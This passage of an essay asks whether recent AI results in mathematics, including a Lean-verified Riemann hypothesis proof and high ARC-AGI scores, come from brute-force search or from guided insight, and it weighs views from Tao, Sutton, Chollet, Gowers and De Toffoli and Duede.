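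A counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and showing that two points, far enough apart, end up in the same place. Finding the right polynomials is much harder. Terence Tao judged that this counterexample was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less surprised, and said that a short counterexample hidden in a tedious search was just what AI should be able to find. The two views are compatible if Tao meant plain enumeration and Blumberg meant a search guided by some mathematical knowledge.

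The essay also describes how Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove another conjecture. The conversation began with "You should do a breakthrough" and contained only three more messages, which essentially told the model to keep going. Rybin still had to choose the conjecture, and someone had to check the answer, but neither task guided the search.

On this account, AI should do best where attempts take little effort and a reliable test exists. But among the 300 problems that papers mention most, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might have expected them to make up most of AI's results, since the essay calls them exactly the kind of thing this method could find.

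The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse at counterexamples. If there were 60 AI results, it would amount to three problems. But the figures are good evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by looking for counterexamples. They are still consistent with the broader prediction, because Lean makes a proof as easy to test as a counterexample. That prediction would be in doubt if AI systems became equally good at work that has no such test, such as choosing which definitions are worth studying.

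### Search and learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that brute force deserves more respect. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power later overtook those programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. In 1997, a program that used massive search beat the world chess champion. Sutton thought the researchers who had relied on human knowledge of chess were bad losers, because they dismissed the result as brute force and said that people didn't play that way.

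Sutton's view predicts that methods designed by experts for one kind of problem will lose to general ones as computing becomes cheaper. Stockfish's move from a handwritten evaluation to a trained network fits this prediction well. The geometry results fit less well, because HAGeo's handwritten heuristics beat the first AlphaGeometry's trained model. Sutton could answer that the prediction applies in the long run, and that AlphaGeometry2 did better than either. But this answer makes the view hard to refute, since any defeat of a general method can count as temporary.

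The Riemann proof is also a mixed case. Claude is a product of general learning and large amounts of computation, but Alpöge gave it a direction that came from years of thinking about the problem. Sutton's view implies that such guidance will soon stop mattering. A clear test would be to give the same model only the statement to be proved, without Alpöge's ideas or the results from October, and see whether it finds a proof.

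In 2019 François Chollet introduced ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each rule works like a small program. The pooled answers of the entries to a 2020 contest solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, and many of those entries tried out combinations of simple grid operations. Simply enumerating short programs was therefore enough to solve a large share of the test.

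OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in a test on the ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, suggested that o3 uses a trained model to guide a search through possible chains of thought, which act as programs written in ordinary language. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. The scores fit a search with diminishing returns, since the extra computation only about halved the share of unsolved puzzles.

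If guidance is what matters, reasoning models should also succeed where enumeration fails. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, was released in 2025 and excluded every puzzle that the 2020 entries had solved. The first reasoning models got only a few per cent of it right, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The kind of enumeration used in 2020 can't explain that result. It is less clear whether the model is searching, because it could instead have learned to recognise the right rule in a few attempts, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

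### New methods that seem natural

In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a test based on the ideas in a proof rather than the procedure used to find it. If language models began to prove theorems by methods that are new, surprising and hard to find by accident, but that seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, he would take this as a good sign of human-level ability for a much wider class of problems. He admits that it is difficult to say exactly which methods would qualify, but expects mathematicians to recognise them.

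The Landau–Siegel result seems to complicate this view, which predicts that a system that only combines large numbers of known techniques will keep producing correct proofs that nobody finds illuminating. Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks of OpenAI's proof, mathematicians had published much simpler versions. Tao called the one by Ben Green of Oxford "particularly elegant". Green found it in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened a later version to three pages by using more elementary methods.

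An elegant argument may therefore exist even if the first proof is ugly, and a model can help find both. But people asked for the simplification and judged when it had succeeded, so the example doesn't show a model finding a natural method by itself.

Claude's chain of √X theta lifts is a stronger candidate. Alpöge found it astonishing at first and then asked what else the length could have been, which is very close to Gowers's description. However, Alpöge is a co-discoverer and an Anthropic employee, so the verdict of other mathematicians will be better evidence than his, and few of them had had time to absorb the proof by early December.

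### Objections to the finished proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that mathematicians can't understand the result, which is a different complaint from brute force. Proofs have traditionally been arguments that people can grasp and share. A reader who follows such an argument has a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone else. With 17 million lines of Lean, almost everyone has to trust the software and the people who ran it.

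This is an objection to the product of a search, and it applies or fails to apply regardless of how the search worked:

| Result | Search | First complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins problem | About eight days, 2.6 million rewriting attempts | 13 lines |
| Pythagorean triples | About 35,000 CPU-hours | Almost 200 terabytes |
| Cycle double cover | Up to 64 agents, just under an hour | Three pages |
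| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks, number of attempts unknown | About 17 million lines |

The Robbins search was long and mechanical but gave a proof that fits on one page. The Riemann proof depended on ideas that impressed an expert, but it came out in a form nobody could read. We therefore can't infer from a proof being unreadable that the method behind it was brute force, or the reverse.

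De Toffoli and Duede are right that checking a proof is different from understanding it. But "empty triumph" goes too far, because mathematicians can now rely on the theorem and its consequences. The proof has also become easier to study. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two new versions. One has about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter than the original, and the other is more readable, with about 300,000 lines. Six independent or alternative kernels accepted the shorter version.

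A readable account is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, already has 265 pages but still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. If De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians want from a proof, the work of explaining this one will continue long after anyone doubts that it is correct.
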